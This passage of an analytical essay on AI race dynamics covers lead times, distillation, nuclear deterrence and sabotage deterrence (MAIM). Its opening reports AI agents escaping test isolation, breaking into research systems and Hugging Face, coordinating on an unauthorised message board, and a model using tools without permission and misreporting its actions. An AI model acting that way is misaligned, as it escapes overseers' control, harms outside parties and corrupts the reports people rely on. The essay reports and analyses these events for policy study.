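Real failures of control have so far been much smaller. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with reduced safeguards, on systems that were supposed to isolate them from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the isolation and broke into parts of the company's research systems and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Three outside investigators then spent a total of six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their finding that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board.

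The agents don't seem to have been hostile. OpenAI said they were only trying to solve the test (Fortune, 2026). A Hugging Face employee who helped reconstruct the attack thought the agent was exploring what it could do, somewhat cautiously. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

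Then in late September OpenAI cancelled the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set. It sometimes used outside tools without permission and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI is keeping the underlying model and plans to train it further.

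These events are strong evidence that a leading developer can't yet reliably confine its AI or make it follow limits. In a statement that appears in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI wrote that alignment and monitoring across the industry were not good enough for companies to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI's agents also broke into Australia's public health insurance system, according to Engadget, so the harm reached people who weren't in the race.

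The evidence that AI could end civilisation is much weaker. OpenAI regained control of its agents, let outsiders investigate and later paused much of its work on its most capable models. Yudkowsky and Soares predict an outcome that requires an AI with lasting goals of its own, which it hides until it is strong enough to defeat people. The published accounts of the July attack instead describe agents that went much too far in pursuing an assigned task. A far more capable AI could do enormous damage in the same way without wanting to harm anyone, and nobody knows whether better training will fix the problem before such an AI exists. According to The Decoder, METR thinks that finding the cause would require outsiders to rerun the models, read complete transcripts and search the training data. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major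 warning shot and might be the last one.

The Astra decision is encouraging in some ways. OpenAI's tests found the problem, and the company gave up a launch on the same day its main rival released a new model, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* points out. But a test can only catch deception that the model fails to hide. Cancelling a release also does nothing about dangers inside the company, and the model mainly responsible in July was a research model OpenAI had never released.

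### Whether it matters who leads

People who want a careful country or company to win can accept most of this, but they reply that someone will probably build superintelligence anyway, and that being careful is harder for an actor that is behind. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, for example, DeepCent suspects its AI is misaligned, but slowing down would put it further behind. So it picks an alignment method that seems quick and won't reduce performance, and the method fails. OpenBrain is able to stop and rebuild because the government then gives it five times DeepCent's computing power.

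The scenario with competing AIs has the opposite pattern. OpenBrain is ahead and spends 3% of its computing power on safety, while Elaris spends 7% and NeuroMorph 9%. The most trustworthy AI comes from Elaris, which had been falling behind. Both patterns were invented for the scenarios, so neither is evidence of how real companies would behave. But a close race puts pressure on the leader as well. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's managers hesitate to stop using Agent-4 because DeepCent is only two months behind. A longer lead would give them time to be careful, if they chose to use it that way.

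Suppose a careful leader would have a 10% chance of losing control of its AI and a careless one 40%. If loss of control kills everyone, even a country with no AI industry would be much safer with the careful leader, and it might reasonably care more about the leader's caution than its nationality. Yudkowsky and Soares would put both figures close to 100%, so for them the choice hardly matters. It also matters little if alignment is so easy that even careless developers would succeed. The choice therefore matters most if alignment is difficult but possible.

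Even if the careful leader aligned its own AI, a trailing actor might build a hostile superintelligence a few months later. The leader's AI could then protect people only if it could defeat the newcomer, restrain it or make a deal with it. OpenBrain's AI can do this in the slowdown ending because it has a large advantage in computing power. With a smaller advantage, it might have to give up as much as Elara-3 does.

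## The view that no lead will last long enough to decide anything

In the scenario with three competing American projects, the most trustworthy AI was only slightly ahead of its rivals and had to bargain with them. Some researchers think every leader will be in roughly that position. If other countries soon get AI almost as good as the leader's, they can defend their computer networks, keep their export markets and turn down unreasonable demands. A country that came second would then lose some income but remain independent.

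### How far ahead is far enough

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) suggests that a decisive strategic advantage may depend on how far one country's AI is ahead of another's. People who want their country to race usually seem to assume instead that AI will reach a level of capability that gives its owner a decisive advantage over everyone with weaker AI, even a rival just one level behind. If the distance is what matters, an AI at level 30 might overwhelm a country whose AI is at level 15 but not one whose AI is at level 29.

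Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether anyone could get far enough ahead to dominate the others. The answer depends on how fast AI improves as well as on how many months separate the competitors. Suppose a lead of 15 capability levels is decisive and the follower is always seven months behind. If AI gains one level a month, the leader is seven levels ahead and can't dominate. If it gains three levels a month, the leader is 21 levels ahead and can. A trailing country could therefore become vulnerable even if it stays the same number of months behind.

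A lead in AI also doesn't immediately bring military superiority. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and think it rather unlikely that anyone will quickly turn AI into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having many drones and other important weapons, and robotics is advancing too slowly for anyone to build them quickly. By the time the leader had built enough of them, its rivals might have the same AI.

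A rival could also close the gap by stealing the leader's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum refer to a five-level security scale, on which only the top level withstands the highest-priority operations of well-resourced states. Observers generally put AI companies at level two or three, and reaching level four or five would take much more than a few months of quick fixes. Helen Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that hackers and insiders can also steal algorithms, training data and hardware secrets.

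Stealing a model still leaves the thief behind, because the leader goes on to build the next one. The thief also needs chips to run the stolen model. American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to an Institute for Progress estimate in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. With a sixteenth of the compute, a thief could run only about a sixteenth as many copies of the model. If the leader's advantage came from billions of automated scientists, the thief would have equally good scientists but far fewer of them.

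### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists, think the quality of the best model matters less than talk of a race implies. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and the slow work of changing how people and organisations operate. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric motors, because their owners had to rearrange buildings and retrain workers. If AI spreads at a similar pace, a seven-month lead is small compared with the time any country needs to make use of the AI it already has.

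Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the countries that rose furthest in past industrial revolutions were those that spread a general-purpose technology through their whole economy, whether or not they invented it. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, but the United States trained many more ordinary engineers, used machine tools across its industries, and became the leading economic power.

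China seems to have taken this idea seriously. In testimony to Congress, Kyle Chan described its "AI Plus" programme, which aims to put AI into manufacturing, health care, education and government services. But Ding has argued elsewhere that China is worse at spreading technology than at inventing it, so his theory doesn't simply favour China, which is behind in models.

Most of the Chinese AI companies let anyone download their best models, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. A small country such as Peru can therefore have AI about half a year behind the frontier without asking anyone's permission. This could change, since Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes signs that Alibaba is moving towards closed releases.

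Slow adoption protects well against falling behind economically, but much less well against a leader whose advantage doesn't depend on wide adoption. A laboratory can use its own model for research the day training finishes, and an intelligence agency can attack foreign networks with a model that no factory has used.

### Strategy-stealing

*The strategy-stealing assumption*, a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, discusses a more abstract reason why followers might be safe. Suppose an AI with goals of its own controls 1% of the world's resources and people control 99%. An argument by Jessica Taylor implies that people should end up with about 99% of the influence over the future. They could divide into 99 groups, each with 1% of the resources and as good at gaining influence as the AI, so by symmetry each group would do as well as the AI. The term "strategy-stealing" comes from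 game theory, where one can sometimes prove that the second player has no winning strategy because the first player could have used it instead.

On this view, a country with 10% of the world's resources can keep about 10% of global influence by copying whatever works for the leader, though it wouldn't catch up.

The symmetry fails if the follower's AI is much worse, because a country can't copy a strategy that only the leader's AI can plan or carry out. It also fails if size is itself an advantage. In the example of two economies where the larger grows faster, the smaller one can copy every decision and still shrink as a share of the total. Copying also doesn't help against a disarming first strike, because the victim has nothing left to strike back with.

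The last difficulty is that the two sides may differ in what they are willing to do. A democracy may understand how a ruthless rival gains influence but refuse to do the same. And an actor that cares less about destruction can threaten one that cares more, which is how Agent-4 and Deep-2 got three quarters of space from a stronger opponent. So strategy-stealing works best when the follower has nearly equal AI and enough time to respond, and the leader also has a lot to lose.

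### What the measured lags measure

Several organisations have tried to measure how far behind the followers are. Epoch AI combines many tests into a general index. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking. CAISI, an American government centre, tests models in five fields, using some unpublished problems. Most of their figures compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is close to comparing China with the United States, because the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese.

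| Source | What it compares | When | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, general index | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | The same | May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | May 2026 | 8 months |
| AISI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

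AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI, did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in that test as a model nearly seven months older. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap narrowed on its tests, while it widened a little on Epoch's general index. Neither change is large. The October figure for hacking comes from different tests, so it doesn't prove that the gap grew again after July.

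Even a model half a year behind can do serious damage. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

All the lags in the table measure how long ago the best model was as good as the follower's model is now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01) distinguishes this from the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier, which is a forecast and much more uncertain. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, matching an American model from 3.4 months earlier, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). But Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, and the 3.4-month lag doesn't predict when an open-weight model will reach that score. AISI gives a similar warning about the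 unusually large jumps in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

Other reports measure the gap in test scores, which makes it look as if China has almost caught up. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6% (2026)* cites Bloomberg Intelligence for the 6% figure, which is for June and is down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. But scores bunch together when a test becomes easy for all the models. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 got 97% on one mathematics competition and GPT-5.5 got 100%. On an unpublished programming test, they got 44% and 78%.

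The measured lag can depend more on the choice of tests than on the choice of unit. DeepSeek's own tests put its model about two months behind, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two, perhaps because developers prepare for them. The newsletter Interconnects AI objects that a few benchmarks have a huge effect on CAISI's total, and that both CAISI and Epoch test programming with simpler tools than developers train their models to use.

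CAISI's scores also show what eight months can mean in practice. On its scale, every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 has 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are 3^(460/200), or about 12.5, times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

### Who is in first place

No company has kept the lead for long. By Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI had the best public model in August 2025, Google in November, OpenAI in December, Google in February 2026 and OpenAI in March. The lead changed four times in seven months, though some of the differences were much smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. In late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall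 behind*.

All of these companies are American. The frequent changes are encouraging for a trailing company with enough chips and money, but they are weak evidence about a trailing country's prospects. Since 2023, China's lag on Epoch AI's index has ranged from four to 14 months.

### The same lag with larger consequences

A lag can stay the same in months while its consequences grow. Suppose the best AI can now complete tasks that take a person 16 hours, that this length doubles every four months, and that a follower is always seven months behind. The follower's AI can now complete tasks that take a person about 4.8 hours. After two years, both figures have doubled six times. The leader's AI can complete tasks of 1,024 hours, about half a year of full-time work, and the follower's can complete tasks of about 304 hours, less than eight weeks.

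The ratio between them is still about 3.4, but the difference has grown from 11 hours to 720. Whether this matters depends on which tasks only the leader's AI can do. If designing a new weapon takes 500 hours of uninterrupted work, the leader's AI can already do it alone, but the follower's won't be able to for a few months. The leader gains only if it can use those months for something its rival can't undo.

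If the doublings also came faster, the ratio would grow too, as in Davidson's example of two economies.

### Copying and computing power

The present lag may be short partly because the followers train on the output of the leaders' models. IFP estimates, as reported by ChinaTalk, that having 16 times as much compute should put the American companies about 13 months ahead. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of the advantage adds only about three months, which favours the view that leads stay short. IFP then estimates that distillation, which is training on the outputs of a better model, removes about half of the 13 months. The remaining six or seven months are close to the lag that Epoch measures.

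In February 2026 Anthropic said Chinese companies had distilled its models through about 16 million exchanges with Claude, roughly 13 million of them by MiniMax. ChinaTalk describes a later campaign by Alibaba that involved 151 million exchanges. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress comes from distillation, and *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) gives a technical reason to take the denial seriously. It argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a good starting point, and that the large gains come later, when the model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check.

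Epoch AI takes a middle position. It guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold, but not by the factor of ten that many developers would need. It also expects copying ideas to help followers little, because leaders copy from followers too, and a follower that learns of a new method may still need about three months to train a model with it.

American companies have recently made distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this and other measures cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI says its testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. But these are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies. Customers who use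 Claude for programming can still see the code it writes and the actions it takes, which are useful training data.

Outsiders can't distil a model until its developer releases it. ChinaTalk's author thinks American companies hold their best models back for longer than Chinese companies do, and so adds about two months to the measured lead. If American companies held models back for even longer, as they did with Mythos, the publicly measured gap could shrink while the real gap grew.

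The followers' access to chips is also getting worse. Tom's Hardware reports that new limits on renting chips in other Asian countries have allegedly forced Zhipu AI to delay releases. It adds that these limits and the obstacles to distillation could together increase the Chinese lag to nine months. Some in the United States want much tighter restrictions. In *2028*, Anthropic argues that stricter export controls and a stop to distillation might "lock in a 12-24 month lead". Anthropic would benefit commercially from both measures, but the lower end of its range fits IFP's estimate of the lead that compute alone should give.

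It is unclear whether a lead of 12 or even 24 months would be enough to dominate anyone. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be to feel safe, and nobody had a clear answer.

### Would AI research feed on itself?

A lead could also grow through automated AI research. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve, a programming agent built on its Gemini models, had found an improvement that cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Models have become far more capable since, but in April 2026 Epoch AI judged that the gains from using AI in AI research were perhaps noticeable, not "game-changing". It expected that to change within a few years, and warned that the gap could then widen even if the difference in compute stayed the same, because the leading companies can run more copies of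 better AIs.

The process sustains itself only if each improvement makes enough further improvement possible. Suppose a first doubling in the quality of AI software leads to r more doublings, those lead to r² more, and so on. If r is 0.5, the total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which never exceeds two doublings, and the burst ends. If r is 1.2, each round is larger than the last, and ten rounds give about 26 doublings.

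The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such a burst will happen, partly because good ideas get harder to find. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson have replied to him. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite both sides and leave the question open. They add that more compute and data seem to bring diminishing returns, which would make it easier to catch up than to stay ahead. However, the returns from better algorithms might not diminish in the same way.

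Experiments are another obstacle. According to Epoch AI, AI companies use most of their compute to run them, and automated researchers would have to wait for the results however fast they worked. That wait would limit the pace of research, like the weak links in Jones and Tonetti's model. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, so a company that gives more chips to its automated researchers has fewer left for its customers. The same shortage would hurt followers more, since they have fewer chips.

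A lead can also grow without a self-sustaining process. Suppose AI lets the leader improve at 1.5 times the usual pace, while a follower with older AI and fewer chips improves at 1.3 times. They start seven months apart. Over two years the leader makes 36 months of ordinary progress and the follower about 31, so the gap grows by more than two thirds, from seven months of ordinary progress to nearly 12. But the leader now makes 12 months of ordinary progress in eight calendar months, so a test that measured the lag in calendar time would show the follower about eight months behind, only one month more than at the start.

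## Can trailing powers deter or stop the leader?

A trailing country has less to fear from a lead of eight or twelve months if it can deter or stop the leader. A nuclear power can threaten to retaliate if the leader attacks. A few states could also try to sabotage the leader's AI before it gives anyone the power to dominate them.

### What a disarming strike would take

In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways a leader could take away a rival's second-strike capability. It could destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks the rival's government would use to order a response, or intercept the missiles the rival still launched. A leader would probably combine these, because good missile defence could make up for a few targets missed in the first strike.

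Submarines are the hardest targets. The oceans are enormous, radar hardly works under water, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could detect faint signals by combining data from many sensors, but the submarines' operators could respond with decoys and jamming. Winter-Levy cites a paper by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for the next 20 years and beyond.

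China and Russia also carry nuclear missiles on trucks. AI may help more against these, since the United States probably already collects more data on them than its analysts can examine. But Lalwani points out that even dummy vehicles and netting over roads would make a search much less certain. A trailing country can use such measures even if its AI is much worse than the leader's.

The effect of cyberattacks on nuclear command is the hardest to predict. Nuclear states have backup networks, and some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground. Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter in which the prime minister may have ordered their commanders to fire if an attack has destroyed the country.

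### How sure the leader must be

One submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so a leader that missed even one could lose dozens of cities. Suppose a rival has ten submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and the leader has a 99% chance of destroying each of them. If the outcomes are independent, the leader has about a 33% chance of destroying all 110 (0.99¹¹⁰). To have a 95% chance, it would need to destroy each target with a probability of about 99.95%.

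The chances may not be independent. If a new kind of sensor found every submarine or none, the leader's overall odds could be much better than this. But then one countermeasure the leader didn't know about could save the whole force, and the leader couldn't rehearse the attack to find out. Lalwani doubts that a president would launch hundreds of nuclear weapons because an AI system claimed to have located all of China's.

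Some strategists would settle for less than total success. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the grounds that losing two cities is much better than losing 20. Most academic experts reply that an attack with even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would be devastating.

American missile defence is far from able to stop a retaliatory strike. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, by Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation, lists 44 American interceptors, each with a 55% chance of stopping a missile. Suppose a rival has 300 missiles and a first strike destroys 90% of them, leaving 30. If the United States fired two interceptors at each of 14 missiles and one at each of the other 16, about ten would get through.

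### Could AI make the weapons cheap enough?

Pimpale thinks cost is the main obstacle to a disarming strike. Surveillance satellites and interceptors in space are known technologies, but no country can afford enough of them. He expects AI to take over much of the engineering and administration by the mid-2030s. A country could then become capable of such a strike two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead in AI.

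He uses the "cost-exchange ratio", which is how much one side has to spend to neutralise each weapon the other side adds. In his example, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so defence costs ten times as much as attack. If AI lets the leader build interceptors for $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the advantage shifts to the defender.

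Pimpale's article forecasts a tenfold cut in the cost of interceptors, which would only make an interceptor as expensive as the missile it targets. Getting it down to a tenth of the missile's cost would take a hundredfold cut. A rival could also add decoys that cost much less than either.

Even a tenfold cost cut may be hard to achieve. In the article's two examples, the rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, direct production and launch costs make up 31–51% of spending. If AI made all their research and administration free, their total costs would fall only two- to threefold. A tenfold cut would also require AI to reduce the direct costs by between two thirds and four fifths. Pimpale replies that these direct costs also include a lot of engineering work, and that many components are expensive mainly because of the research and testing behind them.

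Pimpale's forecast contradicts Stefanick's less than it seems to, because it assumes that the leader keeps a large advantage in AI. In two to five years, a rival seven months behind would have time to match the AI the leader had at the start, and could use it to make its own countermeasures cheaper. Pimpale doesn't say exactly how large the lead must be. He suspects that leads will grow once governments stop researchers from carrying secrets between companies and AI speeds up its own development.

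### Limits that might hold even for superintelligence

James Fearon thinks AI won't make a disarming strike reliable, however capable it becomes. An attack would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test together. AI might simulate them, but it would be very hard to check the simulation without data from real attempts. Fearon's paper appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

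The rival could also choose its moves at random. If missile defence became almost perfect, the rival could find another way to deliver its weapons. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defence.

Fearon means his argument to cover superintelligence. He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort the people in charge of the weapons, but he objects to debates that assume a superintelligence can do anything physics allows. If it could, nobody could plan a defence, and racing to build it wouldn't make sense either, because people couldn't trust even their own government with such power.

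Sudden progress would make the leader harder to stop. Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether the leader's advantage grows faster than its rivals can adapt. Rivals would probably notice if it built thousands of interceptors, but they might not notice if it got much better at analysing data it already had. He still expects political and institutional obstacles to slow the leading power, since it would have to test the new system, change its military plans, and persuade its leaders to take an enormous risk.

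The United States had similar opportunities to attack the Soviet Union and didn't take them. It had nuclear weapons first, and from the 1960s to the 1980s it was sometimes good at tracking Soviet submarines. This is some evidence that a leader might hold back, but it comes from only one country, which could never track every Soviet weapon.

The leader might also get what it wanted without a strike. Pimpale suggests that its rival might give in if the leader displayed its new weapons. But the rival would have time to prepare countermeasures, and it might refuse because it doubted the weapons would work. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A government fighting for its survival will probably accept more risk than one that merely wants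 to dominate it.

Deterrence could survive all this and still become more dangerous. A country that feared for its second-strike capability might build more warheads, drive its launchers faster, or let lower-ranking officers decide whether to fire. All three would make its nuclear force harder to disarm, but Winter-Levy warns that the last two would also make accidents more likely.

### Would AGI win conventional wars?

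Nuclear weapons protect a country's existence better than they protect a disputed border, because a threat to start a nuclear war over a minor territory isn't very believable. The leader in AI might therefore win limited wars even against a nuclear power. Fearon gives the example of Azerbaijan, which took Nagorno-Karabakh partly because it was early to use drones well. He also thinks if China got much better targeting first, it could disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

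But he thinks such advantages are not very new in military history, and he guesses that AGI would favour defenders once more than one state had it. Attackers have to cross open ground, where better surveillance and targeting make them easier to hit. If each side also fears that the other has hacked its systems, neither can be confident that a complicated operation will work, which makes starting a war riskier.

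Other contributors to the collection doubt that anyone would be the only one with AGI for long. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the major powers to reach each important stage of AI at nearly the same time. Even a country that got ahead would be unsure how large its lead was or how long it would last, so it would have less reason to gamble on a war. Karl Mueller of RAND doesn't expect AGI before the 2030s and thinks armies would then need more than a few years to adopt it widely.

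A later RAND report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), recommends that the American military use AI in ways that rely on mass, deception, cyber resilience and "mission command" (letting junior commanders decide how to carry out their orders). Having the best model would help with some of these. But mass also requires factories that can build weapons in large numbers, and a country that is behind in AI may have more of these factories.

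People who expect superintelligence soon object that these papers assume much weaker AI. The objection is valid against Vaynman and Volpe, who write about AI that matches or surpasses people at most economically valuable work, and against Mueller, who assumes slow adoption. Miles Brundage, also in the collection, disagrees on timing and forecasts that AI will be capable of most valuable computer-based work by 2027.

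The reply works less well against Fearon, whose argument explicitly covers superintelligence. He argues that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, training and thousands of decisions by people with conflicting interests. A leader whose AI ran the factories would avoid many of those decisions, but it would still have to build the drones. If Binder is right that physical output could double about once a year after some slower early doublings, a lead of a few months wouldn't be long enough to build an overwhelming army.

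Fearon's case is much less reassuring for a country with neither AGI nor nuclear weapons. He guesses that defenders would benefit, but he assumes they have AGI too. He also accepts that being the only side able to disable the enemy's command and communications could greatly help an attacker, at least for a while. A middle power facing such an attacker might lose a war before it could get comparable AI.

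### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A trailing power that doubts its ability to deter a future superintelligence might try to prevent the leader from building it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. If a state races for a monopoly on superintelligence, it will either lose control of the AI, which endangers everyone, or keep control of it, which endangers its rivals. Either outcome gives the rivals a reason to disable the project. If every superpower knows this, none should expect a bid for dominance to succeed.

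They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes relations between the AI superpowers, and that it could postpone superintelligence without a treaty. A rival could respond to a dangerous project in increasingly aggressive ways:

1. It spies on the developer's staff and facilities.
2. It secretly sabotages the project, so that training fails or produces a worse model.
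3. It openly attacks data centres or their power plants with cyberweapons.
4. It attacks them physically, for example with missiles.
5. It attacks many data centres, or threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They don't want the standoff to last for decades, and they hope the threat of sabotage will persuade states to open their projects to inspection.

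The analogy with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because a nuclear war could destroy the aggressor's country, while sabotage might destroy only its project. Suppose a state values success at 10 and failure through sabotage at −2. If the probability of sabotage is q, the expected value of trying is 10(1 − q) − 2q, which is positive unless q is above about 83%. If failure instead meant nuclear war, valued at −1,000, a probability of about 1% would be enough to deter the state. The threat of sabotage therefore has to be much more reliable than the threat of nuclear retaliation, unless sabotage could easily lead to a wider war.

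### Objections to MAIM

**Detection.** A rival can't respond in time if it doesn't know how far the leader has got, and Mueller expects progress towards AGI to be hard for outsiders to monitor precisely. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that spying on AI companies is fairly easy, and that inspections could reveal what spies miss. AI companies currently protect their models poorly against theft, which supports the claim about spying, but a leader that feared sabotage would have a strong reason to improve its security. Satellites can locate large data centres but can't detect better algorithms running inside them.

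**Red lines.** Amadori and his co-authors object that AI research has no clear line for a rival to cross. Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, worry most about "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research entirely without people. But AI might take over this work gradually, and rivals could disagree about when people had stopped contributing. Hendrycks and colleagues list the choice of thresholds among the "wicked problems", which have no final technical solution. They want rivals to explain in advance which actions would bring which response. Mueller warns that an explicit line shows an opponent how far it can safely go, and that American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out the threats behind such lines.

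**Hidden or dispersed computing.** A leader could put its data centres underground. Hendrycks and his co-authors estimate that this would take three to five times as long as building ordinary ones and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also sabotage the site during construction.

Spreading the computers over many sites may be a better defence. Mueller thinks the size and diversity of the American AI industry already make it difficult to attack effectively. If American laboratories have 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, as the Institute for Progress estimates, China would have to destroy about 94% of it to draw level. Stopping one training run would be much easier, but the developer might restart it elsewhere. The MAIM paper acknowledges that AI development may one day need less centralised computing, and suggests that AI inspectors could then check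 what a data centre was doing without revealing its secrets.

**Escalation.** An attack big enough to cripple the American AI industry would be easy to attribute and could start a war with a nuclear power. A smaller attack might stay secret, but Mueller expects attacks that are easy to hide to have less effect. This is a serious problem for MAIM, since a trailing power may have to choose between sabotage that achieves too little and an attack that risks its own destruction. To reduce the danger, Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to develop better cyberattacks, so that they won't need missiles, and to build data centres far from cities.

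Iran has already struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf with drones. But those strikes hit Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, which have no nuclear weapons, so they are weak evidence about whether a state would risk attacking a data centre in a nuclear power such as the United States or China.

Some critics would rather reduce the threat of attack than rely on it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that, however the race turns out, the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter its adversaries' AI-enabled weapons.

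Resilience would undermine MAIM, which works only if rivals can disable each other's projects. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore propose formal understandings against fortifying data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences. A leader would be reluctant to agree if it thought its rivals might attack anyway. Mueller notes that deliberately leaving the American industry vulnerable would also be difficult, because many private companies own most of it.

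### When a preventive attack looks rational

A trailing power has the most reason to attack if it expects to lose the race, thinks that losing would be disastrous, and believes that attacking now would work better than attacking later. It must also expect the attack to delay the leader long enough to change the outcome. Attacking a leader that can rebuild its data centres in a year might only make it more hostile.

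Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese officials think an American superintelligence would bring a 40% chance of subjugation, and that an attack would halve it. They would attack if they saw a 10% risk of the attack starting a war as bad as subjugation, but not if they saw a 30% risk. If they thought the chance of subjugation was only 10%, an attack would reduce it by just five percentage points, and even a 10% risk of war would be too high. A secure nuclear deterrent therefore gives a trailing country less reason to attack, because it makes subjugation less likely if the country waits. It also makes the leader more cautious.

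A Chinese official who agrees with Fearon would therefore have little reason to bomb American data centres, while one who agrees with Pimpale would have reason to act early, because sabotage may come too late once the leader has trained a sufficiently capable AI. Officials' beliefs matter more here than who is right, and Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military value of AGI to an insecure rival.

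China also has alternatives to attacking. Mueller suggests it might let the United States build AGI first, then steal or copy the results and try to put them to better use. China's leaders might also doubt that Washington could control AGI built by a private company. But governments sometimes attack out of desperation even when their chances are poor, as Japan did in 1941.

RAND has studied these incentives without quantifying the risk. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out a framework of variables that affect the risk and applies it to AGI. The newsletter Import AI summarizes a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, as finding that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial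 general*, a RAND summary reposted in Spanish, says uncertainty might increase the pressure to attack, but might also make leaders unwilling to take great risks against a danger they can't measure.

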